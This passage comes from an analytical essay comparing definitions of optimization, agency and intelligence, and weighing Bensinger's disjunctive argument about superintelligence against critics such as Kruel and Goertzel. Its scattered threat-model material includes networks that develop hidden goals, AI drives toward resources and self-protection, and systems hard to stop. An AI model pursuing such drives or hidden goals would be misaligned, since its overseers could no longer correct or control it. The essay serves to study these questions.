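The same example illustrates Yudkowsky's second condition, which is that no better description leaves out the goal. If a 60-bit physical rule predicts all thirty outcomes exactly, it is a better description than the message with the goal, which takes 110 bits. This condition excludes the volcano and the pinball, because short accounts of how lava and balls move predict their behaviour. It also excludes the bottle cap, as Filan conceded, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer".

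Filan was uncomfortable with this solution. He thought a program that pursues a goal imperfectly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer. But it might fail the message-length test, at least for people who have the code. Yudkowsky had accepted this dependence on the observer, and called his second condition "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". For example, someone playing against Deep Blue does best to predict that it will win, but an observer with the code and enough computing power can work out every move.

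One of Filan's commenters accepted this conclusion and said that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand the mechanism. His example was bubbles in boiling water, which are born, travel, grow, split, merge and die, much like bacteria. He thought that nobody feels sorry for a bubble, partly because we know how bubbles work. Filan answered that even if he understood a simple decision-making algorithm down to the physical level, it would still seem to him to be optimizing.

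Filan wanted a firmer definition for a practical reason. Engineers who train a neural network may unknowingly produce one that itself optimizes, for a target that only resembles the one they chose. They would like to detect this from the code before they run it. A definition that applies only to systems we can't predict in detail is of little use to them, because they have the code. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he regards agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but that as far as he knew nobody had found a definition that captures it.

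### Returning to a target

*The ground of optimization* also treats the question as a physical one, but without looking for a goal inside the machine. Flint starts with a program that computes the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly improving it. If somebody overwrites the current guess with another number partway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, if somebody removes a wall overnight from a house under construction, the builders will put it back and finish the house.

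Both are optimizing systems by Flint's definition, because they reach a small set of targets from a broad range of starting points despite disturbances. He calls that range the basin of attraction. The system includes everything involved, so the builders, the bricks and the site form one system. The definition excludes several of the hard cases:

- Billiard balls come to rest somewhere, but if you move one ball while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else.
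- A satellite that gets a push goes into a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one.
- A capped bottle has no target smaller than its basin, since both consist of the arrangements with the water inside. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

The liver of a person trying to earn money is part of an optimizing system made up of that person and the economy around him. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver does the optimizing, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He takes the same view of a tree, which grows to its full height even if somebody cuts off branches, although no separate part directs its growth.

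A ball in a valley does count, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside. A room with a thermostat presumably counts too. *Defining optimization*, an undated set of notes, calls such cases "attractors as boring optimization" and lists them as a difficulty for nearly every definition, because people are interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. Flint treats the difference between boring and impressive optimization as one of degree. If we add a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. He also notes that a tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different target, while no tiny change to the ball would send it somewhere else.

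In a comment on the essay, a reader passed on a colleague's attempt to apply the definition to natural selection. The colleague took the basin to be every arrangement of matter on a planet that includes living things, and the target to be the arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. If a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining species settle into a balance. Many such balances are possible. The colleague concluded that selection never optimized for intelligence. Life settled into a balance that happened to include intelligence, and may still leave it, since humans may turn out to be a predator of this kind.

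On this account natural selection is an optimization process, as Yudkowsky thinks, but its target is balance. For Yudkowsky, evolution favors genes that leave more descendants, and the overly successful predator leaves more descendants until it starves. The same process can therefore count as optimization under both definitions but have a different target under each. The colleague's target is also rather vague, because whether life on a planet counts as "roughly stable" depends on whether one considers a century or a hundred million years.

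Flint's definition does not specify exactly how small the target has to be. A commenter asked whether a system would qualify if its target included every configuration but one. A reviewer made the more serious objection that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and the reviewer took this to be what Yudkowsky meant by "cross-domain". If the definition leaves out learning, the dangers of optimizing systems include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from those for AI. Bensinger's definition is closer than Flint's to the reviewer's idea of an agent because it refers to a wide variety of circumstances.

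### Agents and devices

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and their colleagues have since turned both approaches into formal tests. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed the message-length idea. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" is something that acts, more or less competently, to achieve a goal. They give each kind of description an even chance at the start and update on what the system does. If $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents they consider, and $M_d$ is the same for devices, then

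$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move based on what is in front of them and their last move. The possible agents each want one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did.

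An inefficient route could be even stronger evidence of an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still favoured by a factor of nearly 100,000 because the balloon was so hard to reach. Random wandering was difficult to describe as either an agent or a device, and was classified as a device with a probability of 92%.

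Some of these results depend on which goals the researchers allowed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classified as an agent if agents could change their goals, and otherwise as a device. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so they never compared that description with the mechanical one.

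Allowing every possible device and goal creates a different problem. A short program, called an interpreter, can convert any goal into a device that pursues it, so a system's description as an agent can never be shorter than its description as a device by more than the interpreter's length. One could penalize devices for computing time, but the time agents spend planning would not be counted, and everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing goals more heavily, for example by counting each bit of their description twice. The test can be too strict or too loose depending on how these penalties are set.

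In their informal examples, a falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only reacts to the current position, but there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, because it is much easier to say that it wants to win than to list its millions of parameters.

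### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly like something trying to stop the water. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has behaviour too short to compress. They also criticize Flint for leaving open which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

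One proposal is that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is one, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The idea leads to a procedure for experiments. In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares and goes left or right across ice. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left.

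A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, then change how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer adapts to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. This test is more precise than Bensinger's comparison of the world with and without the system, because it disconnects goals and by-products one at a time to tell them apart.

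Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also misidentify other things as decisions.

Their test excludes the thermostat, because if somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The bottle cap should likewise fail the test alone but pass together with its design process, which makes the suggestion that it is downstream from an optimizer more precise. The authors think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process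 that creates them.

The same reasoning applies to trained AI systems. A network that has finished learning to play a game usually won't adapt if its moves start having different effects, so the network alone is not an agent, though the training process is. AlphaGo's network, which seemed clearly an agent to Orseau and colleagues, probably isn't one by this standard, because it would presumably play the same way if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won.

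*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nonetheless builds its notion of "functional agency" on the definition. It also notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency in machines than people set for agency in humans.

The 2024 measure of goal-directedness gives different results again. It scores how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a random guess does. A bottle cap can do only one thing, so a random guess is already right and the cap scores zero. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating should get the full 1 bit, like the mouse that always goes to the cheese. In 2026, researchers looked for a map of the grid inside a language model, which came nearer to what Filan wanted because they examined the mechanism. But they already knew which target to look for, and engineers worried about a hidden goal would not.

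Bensinger could adopt any of these tests to avoid attributing goals to volcanoes, but a strict test may also exclude machines he was worried about. A system with a frozen policy could do great damage as long as the world kept working as it had during training. If such a system failed Kenton and colleagues' test, we would learn only that it might stop being effective if the world changed.

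## What other accounts of intelligence say it leaves out

A program that sorts ten different names into alphabetical order can start from any of 3,628,800 arrangements and always finishes with the same one. That is nearly 22 bits of optimization power, and it takes hardly any computing. By Bensinger's definition, the program falls short of intelligence mainly because it can't do anything else. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most people wouldn't call such a program intelligent. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and by that definition the program has none. It already has a complete sorting method and enough time to run it, and sorting one list doesn't change how it sorts the next.

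A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word, while a working definition proposes a use for some purpose. Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for a definition of probability. The definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. These requirements can conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them differently.

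Bensinger's definition is simple and can apply to people, animals and machines. It isn't exact, because it doesn't say how varied the circumstances must be. Whether it is fruitful depends on its purpose. Wang wants a definition that helps AI builders decide which features of the human mind to reproduce, whereas Bensinger wanted to predict what a finished machine would do to the world. To that extent, they disagree only about how to use the word "intelligence". A machine that stopped learning the day it was switched on might lack intelligence in Wang's sense and still do enormous damage.

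A machine probably couldn't cope with a wide variety of circumstances without adapting, since nobody can prepare it for everything in advance. Bensinger could then treat adaptation as he treats modelling, as something a powerful machine needs in practice but that needn't be part of the definition of intelligence.

### Minds without a fixed target

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute, see intelligence as open-ended self-organization. A system and its surroundings develop in close contact, in ways that nobody can fully know, and the system outgrows its earlier form. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, contrasts this with the view he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. As he reads them, both picture an intelligent system as a reward maximizer and worry about a very capable one that is rewarded for something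 foolish, such as making paperclips. He thinks they have mistaken a problem with one way of building AI for a problem with AI in general.

Bensinger's definition requires a system to steer towards "some set of specific complex events", though it doesn't mention reward. Suppose a woman takes up the violin to please her father, comes to love it, and later gives it up to repair instruments. She steers towards something at each stage, but no simple target covers her whole life. Bensinger argues that a mistake in a seed AI persists because the system keeps using its first criteria to judge changes to itself. That step of the argument fails if capable systems usually outgrow their first criteria, as the woman does.

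This view doesn't imply that people would be safe, since goals that develop unpredictably may end up anywhere. Goertzel himself describes the future on this view as wide open and uncertain. He grants that the arguments for danger have some logical foundation, but part of his complaint is that people show a disaster is possible and then talk as if they had shown it to be likely.

Roko told Yudkowsky in 2008 that his own mind was not an optimization process. A rational maximizer won't knowingly change its utility function, but Roko had seen no evidence that other minds tend to become maximizers as they rewrite themselves. He also warned against building a maximizer just because the mathematics is simple, and against applying the idea to everything because it is new and appealing. If he is right, maximizers are only one kind of powerful AI that people might build.

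### One scale or many abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they reject placing every system on a line from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list and weigh them, so equally plausible models might give the same system very different scores. Taking humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours what our species is good at over abilities we lack, such as detecting electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

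Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar ways. For example, engineers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding against critics who took these errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

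This weakens Loosemore's demand for proof that an AI could reason absurdly about human happiness and brilliantly about everything else. If abilities don't have to improve together, that combination is less surprising, though Bensinger's argument doesn't require it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think AI will probably go on combining superhuman strengths with weaknesses that few humans have. They consider this much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually everything. If they are right, superintelligence in the usual sense might never arrive. But a machine that was very bad at folding laundry could still be very hard to stop if it was superb at hacking, persuasion and planning.

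The engineer Eric Drexler treats general capability as a collection of services rather than a single agent. One system might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. Together with its users, such a collection could satisfy Bensinger's definition, since Yudkowsky had always allowed that the steering may be spread out. But whoever ordered the work would set the targets. Drexler's account therefore differs in its predictions as well as its terminology, because an error in one service's goal need not become the goal of the whole collection.

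*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's book switches between three meanings of "intelligence". It may mean the ability to do most or all of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The post judges how plausible four of Bostrom's predictions are under each meaning:

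| Prediction | All human mental abilities | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every "superpower", such as hacking and persuasion | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Its goals never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

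No single meaning of intelligence makes all four claims likely. For example, Bostrom uses the first meaning when he argues that a machine better than humans at every mental task would also be better at building AIs. He then describes the machine's intelligence as growing in proportion to its current level, which requires intelligence to be a single quantity.

A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Goertzel credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a similar answer, that "intelligence" can be a grab-bag of capabilities as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. This seems right, because rapid self-improvement depends on whether each generation of AI is better at building the next, which doesn't require all its abilities to improve together.

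Bensinger's definition is closest to the third meaning but doesn't fit neatly in that column. Many circumstances on Earth involve people, and a machine that couldn't use language or anticipate what people will do would fail in many of them. A machine that did very well by his definition would therefore need several of the abilities in the second row as means to its ends, but it wouldn't need to question its own goals. According to the post, a machine able to reflect on moral dilemmas probably wouldn't stay devoted to paperclips. That claim is about whether real intelligence brings good values with it, which we can't settle by counting abilities.

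### Whether the word carries the conclusion

The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, asked readers for their best arguments for or against it. One reader described a conversation he had had several times. He asks someone to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and chooses whichever leads to the most paperclips. The other person objects that such a machine wouldn't be truly intelligent. He answers, "Who cares about definitions of words?", because the result of building the machine would be the same whatever people called it. Matt Simpson suggested saying "outcome pump" instead of "AI", and Paul Crowley suggested "a really powerful optimization process".

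Another commenter objected that Crowley's phrase assumed what he needed to prove. He compared it to a dispute over whether the Moon is made of Gouda, in which someone proposes replacing the vague word "Moon" with "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". Accepting the new name would concede the point. He worried that outsiders would see the phrase as a sneaky attempt to shift the burden of proof. Defenders of the phrase replied that "intelligence" has misleading associations too, and that humans are also powerful optimization processes.

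The commenter Dmytry gave a more specific reason for suspicion. He described a program that designs an aeroplane wing by running a fluid simulator a vast number of times. People see how powerfully it searches and imagine a machine that would improve real wings just as relentlessly, but that machine couldn't run that many real trials. It would have to model the world, search within the model, and then connect the result to real objects. A program that finds a one-in-a-billion wing has achieved about 30 bits of optimization inside the simulator, but may have changed nothing outside it.

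Dmytry is right that the same word covers both cases, and that anyone predicting danger has to explain how a machine gets from one to the other. A partial answer in the thread is that a machine with an accurate enough model can use it to check the consequences of different actions and then carry one out in the real world. Whether engineers will build such machines is an engineering question, which renaming intelligence doesn't help to answer.

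Dmytry also complained that only the frightening kind of AI changes its environment to achieve a result fixed in advance. Evolution has no such result, and nobody could have told the ancient Egyptians what mankind was working towards. He proposed calling this kind "scary AI" and agreeing that it is scary by definition. His objection is weaker against Bensinger's definition, which doesn't say that the result is fixed in advance and also applies to a good cook.

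His best example was an agent that tries to disturb the world as little as possible. If two such agents have the same aims, the more intelligent one may change its surroundings less. When the agents also have a task, such as fetching coffee, Yudkowsky's measure can account for this, because coffee with nothing broken ranks above coffee with a smashed vase. But suppose an agent's only aim is to leave the world as it would have been without the agent. Bensinger identifies a system's goals by looking for whatever happens more often when the system is present, so if this agent succeeds completely, he will find none.

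Wei Dai focused on how AI is built rather than on the word "intelligence". He pointed out that an AI's design limits the motives it can have. An upload, which is a digital copy of a human mind, would start with roughly human motives, and it seems impossible to make one that wants only paperclips. The orthogonality thesis therefore assumes that people can build certain types of AI, such as general optimization programs that accept a wide range of objectives. He didn't think that was a safe assumption yet. Another commenter added that developers might avoid the danger by choosing a design in which goals and abilities are harder to separate.

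In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong begins his defence of a narrower version of the thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He considers both theoretical agents such as AIXI and physically possible ones. One possible design for each goal would be enough to establish this, so he doesn't need a general account of what goes on inside intelligent systems. But we still wouldn't know which designs people will build first, which was Wei Dai's question.

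### Prediction and steering

Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, defended the use of an imprecise working definition with the example of self-driving cars. The term may or may not cover a car that follows a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but could steer itself only if somebody had programmed each turn. The lack of an exact definition doesn't seem to have slowed the cars' development much. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip.

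A vague definition does little harm to engineers improving a car, as in Muehlhauser's example, but it can mislead someone like Bensinger, who draws conclusions from the definition itself. Muehlhauser's more useful argument is that we should define intelligence by outward performance because that is usually what we care about, for instance when we ask whether an AI could replace workers or improve itself without help. We may also care whether a machine is conscious, but we already have the word "conscious" for that.

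*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case by comparing intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all convert some other form of energy into motion. The supplement likewise defines intelligence as whatever performs prediction and steering. It says "Words are just words" and doesn't object to people defining intelligence differently elsewhere.

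The supplement's definition includes prediction, unlike Bensinger's. The stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate. According to the supplement, each performs part of what intelligence does, in a narrow domain. Bensinger's wording fits Stockfish much better than it fits the market.

The two kinds of work are separated because prediction has an objective standard. Suppose we train an AI by rewarding it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, and it estimates an 80% chance of a blue sky. If it reports its actual estimate, 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it reports 100% for blue, it averages 0.8, so this training teaches it to overstate its confidence.

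The remedy is to reward the logarithm of the probability. If the AI reports a probability $q$ for blue, its average score is

$$0.8\log_2 q + 0.2\log_2(1-q)$$

This is highest, at about −0.72, when $q$ is 0.8. Reporting 99% gives about −1.34, and reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty. The logarithm also gives the same total whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. According to the supplement, no other scoring rule has both advantages.

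Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict. Leike's finding that the choice of reference machine matters far less for pure prediction than for acting gives this some support. According to the supplement, steering does not converge in this way, because there is no common standard for which outcomes count as success. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and Bob loves pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. Likewise, two skilled generals may fight for opposite sides.

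This is close to Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring, but it adds a claim about training. More data and computing power may automatically correct an AI's mistaken predictions, because the AI keeps getting evidence of its errors, but they won't automatically correct a goal that people dislike. Someone who avoids the word "intelligence" would still have to decide whether this claim is true.

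If Anyone Builds It also offers a partial answer to Roko. It cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which roughly implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes something or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. For example, Aesop's fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch them for a small fee and the fox refuses, he has either wasted the effort of jumping or missed a bargain. Roko can still be right that his mind isn't an optimization process, but then it wastes something. The theorem doesn't show that minds eliminate this waste when they rewrite themselves, and the supplement grants that no finite mind is perfectly efficient.

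Engineers also can't easily build a system that predicts without steering. To predict the physical world well, a system may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. If so, a superhumanly good predictor would also be a capable planner, and its makers would have to worry about what it was planning for.

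In a recent LessWrong discussion, one writer tried to define the danger more narrowly, proposing that people who fear superintelligence are really afraid of "relentless, creative resourcefulness". A system with this quality keeps trying after it fails, finds entirely new ways to look at a problem, and makes unusual use of whatever resources it can find. One reader said that the old definition of intelligence as optimization across many domains already implied this. The writer agreed that the idea wasn't new, but thought the wording made it easier to see which kinds of AI might be safer. In the writer's view, language models had done difficult work mostly by drawing on a great deal of knowledge and matching patterns, so people might get useful work from AI without making it relentless.

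Readers of the proposal disputed this prediction. One said that relentlessness is trivial to add by running a model inside a program that makes it keep going. Others answered that models run this way often got stuck repeating hopeless attempts, and that they lacked the ability to tell which attempts are worth pursuing. If they are right, a model that seems safe because it gives up easily could become much more dangerous as its judgment improves, even if nobody sets out to make it relentless.

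## The argument from intelligence being a disjunctive concept

Bensinger's argument fits into one sentence. Because intelligence is a broad, disjunctive concept and Friendliness is not, he expected critics to have trouble showing that a superintelligence is impossible, or that its makers would first have to understand Friendliness. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

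1. Many kinds of system, producing many kinds of outcome, would count as intelligent.
2. Very few of them would count as Friendly.
3. The more ways there are to satisfy a description, the easier it is to build something that satisfies it.
4. It is therefore hard to show that nobody can build a superintelligence.
5. It is also hard to show that people need a theory of Friendliness to build one.

Bensinger doesn't say that a broader description is easier to satisfy, but without a premise like that, the number of ways to satisfy it has no bearing on what people can build.

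He claims only that the opposite views are difficult to defend, which doesn't establish that his own are true. His argument also includes no estimate of how likely a superintelligence is, which anyone deciding whether to fund research on Friendliness would want to know.

A Friendly superintelligence is a superintelligence, so building a Friendly one can't be easier than building one of any kind. But the two tasks could be equally hard if every workable method depended on a theory of Friendliness, because anybody able to build a superintelligence would then already know how to make it Friendly. To show that building a Friendly one is harder, Bensinger needs the premise about the number of ways to build a superintelligence.

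### Whether more ways make a thing easier

The premise holds for random choice. A card drawn at random is a heart one time in four and the ace of hearts one time in 52. But engineers don't choose designs at random, and a problem with more solutions can be harder to solve. In Toby Ord's two problems, pleasant music files far outnumber strings of one repeated digit but are much harder to produce.

"Disjunctive" can also mean several things here:

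- Many outcomes would count. A machine can be intelligent whether it steers towards paperclips, staples or a cure for malaria.
- Many designs would work. Engineers could get the same ability from quite different machinery.
- Many research routes are open. People have several promising ways to look for a working design.

Bensinger's definition mentions "some set of specific complex events" without saying which, so it establishes only that many outcomes would count. Being free to choose among targets doesn't reduce the ability a machine needs to reach the one it chooses. In a world with 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a machine could aim at any of them, but reaching that exact outcome would take 10 bits of optimization. The task gets easier only if we choose the target after seeing the outcome.

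The freedom to choose any goal helps with one objection that Bensinger attributed to Kruel, that getting a machine to pursue any definite goal is extraordinarily hard. Engineers can pick the goal that is easiest to specify, but they still have to build a machine that can pursue it across many circumstances.

The definition also allows any design inside the machine, but this does not show that many designs would work. A starship could be any machine that carries people to another star within their lifetimes, whether it uses fusion, antimatter or a sail pushed by a laser, but it may be that nobody can build one. Kruel gives a similar example in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. Half a gram of antimatter would make a weapon as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and physics allows people to produce it, but by his figures producing that much would take two billion years.

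Bensinger could answer that a denial is hard to defend because a sceptic would have to rule out every design. But a sceptic could rule out many designs at once with a general law, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines whether they use wheels, magnets or water. Still, nobody in the debate had such a law against superintelligence, and human brains show that no law excludes human-level intelligence. To that extent, Bensinger is right that a flat denial is hard to defend.

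### Adding up routes and steps

Suppose researchers are following five routes to superintelligence, each with a 10% chance of success. If the routes are independent, all five fail with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, so that either all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 10%. Now suppose there is one route with five required steps, each with an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing the route is only $0.8^5$, or 33%.

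The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. The disaster is at most as probable as the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. The page also shows that writers disagree about which model suits AI. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, whereas Nate Soares argued in 2022 that any of several conditions could cause it.

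Real routes to superintelligence are probably neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. A LessWrong reader once asked the author of a disjunctive case for danger how hard he had tried to imagine each of his arguments on the assumption that the others were false. We can ask the same about these routes. If the first has a 10% chance, but the chances of the others fall to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% as each failure makes us more pessimistic, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. Progress on one route can also help with others. Another commenter expected genetic engineering to produce people much better at programming, which would speed up work on AI. In that case, 10% for each route may be too low.

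### Mary at the supermarket

Kruel had objected to the word "disjunctive" before his debate with Bensinger. In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* he considers the prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The prediction looks disjunctive if we list reasons for her to go, since she may be hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. It looks conjunctive if we list what has to be true, since she must have money, she must need something, and the shop must be open. He adds that he doesn't know whether Mary is a human or a dog.

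Suppose there is a 90% chance that Mary has money, a 50% chance that the shop is open, and an independent 50% chance of each of the three needs. She then has at least one need with probability 87.5%, and the chance that she buys something is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.875, or about 39%. Adding more needs can never raise this chance above 45%, because buying anything requires money and an open shop.

A commenter called Kruel's question a false dichotomy, because we can logically rewrite any such claim either as a list of alternatives, each with its own requirements, or as a list of requirements, each with alternative ways to meet it. He seems right, and his point counts against Bensinger as much as against Kruel. We can't use the word "disjunctive" to judge how likely a superintelligence is until we know what all the routes to it have in common.

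Kruel suspected that the common requirements were hidden in vague terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement". He argued that if we defined these terms exactly, each would become a long list of claims that must all be true. Spelling out a term doesn't make what it describes less probable, though we may find that our first estimate was too high. Adding a claim that follows from the others doesn't lower the probability either.

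Bensinger relied on this last point in 2013. Kruel had complained that the drives people expect in an advanced AI, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, were extra complications that programmers would have to get right. Bensinger replied that a simple hypothesis can have complicated results. He thought that few goals require great reasoning ability without also requiring many material resources, so a machine that found reasoning useful would probably find resources useful too, even if nobody had programmed it to seek them. If he is right, an able machine that seeks resources is almost as likely as an able machine of any kind.

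The same check applies to a list of Kruel's own. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he gives five premises for an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which an AI keeps making itself better at improving itself:

- Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
- It is physically possible.
- It is economically feasible.
- It is what happens by default when people create a general AI.
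- People develop general AI quickly.

He concludes that the case is "not disjunctive, but rather strongly conjunctive". He assigns no numbers, but a reader might give each premise 80% and multiply, which again yields 33%. That is correct only if each 80% is the chance of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. If 80% is the overall chance that fast self-improvement is economically feasible, it already accounts for whether it is logically and physically possible, because it could not be feasible otherwise. Multiplying by 80% for each of the last two premises then gives 51%.

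The list also sets a stricter standard than Bensinger's conclusion requires. A superintelligence that took people a century to develop would still be a superintelligence and might still arrive before a theory of Friendliness.

### From thermostats to superintelligence

"Intelligent" is a broad concept partly because even thermostats may qualify, but Bensinger's conclusion is about superintelligence. Similarly, fleas, frogs and horses can all jump, but we can't infer from the number of animals that can jump whether any of them could clear the Eiffel Tower.

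A fair comparison would hold ability constant and compare the number of superintelligences that would be Friendly with the number that would not. There may still be a vast number of outcomes a superintelligence could steer towards. Counting thermostats doesn't help us find out whether many designs, only one, or none could reach that level of ability.

The best reply on Bensinger's behalf is that ability comes in degrees and people can improve it step by step. A chess program that wins slightly more often is useful, and its makers can measure the gain and build on it. People don't have to find a superintelligence among all possible machines in a single step. Evolution reached human intelligence through a series of small changes, and Armstrong takes this as proof that a process of that kind can produce minds like ours. On this view, the easy members of the concept matter because people can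 start with them and work up to the harder ones.

Kruel doubted that anybody could define "more intelligent" well enough for an AI to aim at it. Evolution produced cats without intending to, he wrote, but someone who wanted an AI to create "qucks" would first have to say what a quck is, and nobody knows. He thought that telling a program to optimize its own optimizing would be like telling a car to find the shortest route from Gotham City to Atlantis.

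A commenter answered that nobody has to define intelligence for the machine. It needs a goal, such as making paperclips, a way to copy itself without losing that goal, and a habit of trying things and working out why they succeeded. It will notice that certain changes help it model the world, that better models lead to more paperclips, and that it should make more of those changes. This answers the complaint about definitions, but it assumes that the machine can already judge whether a change to its own code will help, which is a large part of what its builders would have to achieve.

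Improvement may also get harder with each step. Kruel quotes an interview with Shane Legg on the possibility that even the best algorithms gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* he complains that people treat intelligence as "a cornucopia that can sprout an abundance of novelty". He also asks whether a chimpanzee's brain, running a million times faster, would soon reach the human level, and if not, why a faster human-level mind should do any better. This is a good objection to the view that speed alone is enough. But people, unlike chimpanzees, study how brains work and write programs, so a human-level machine would have ways to improve itself that a fast chimpanzee lacks.

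Recent work treats the size of each step as a mathematical question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the feedback that arises when AI helps with AI research. It finds that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential. The "generation time", or the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, is an important factor in the analysis.

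That time might affect how fast ability grows. If the first doubling of ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But if each round of the loop gives one doubling and takes at least a month, growth soon settles at one doubling a month. Bensinger's conclusion holds in either case, since slower growth may still reach superintelligence. It fails only if growth stops before that point.

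### A replaceable utility function

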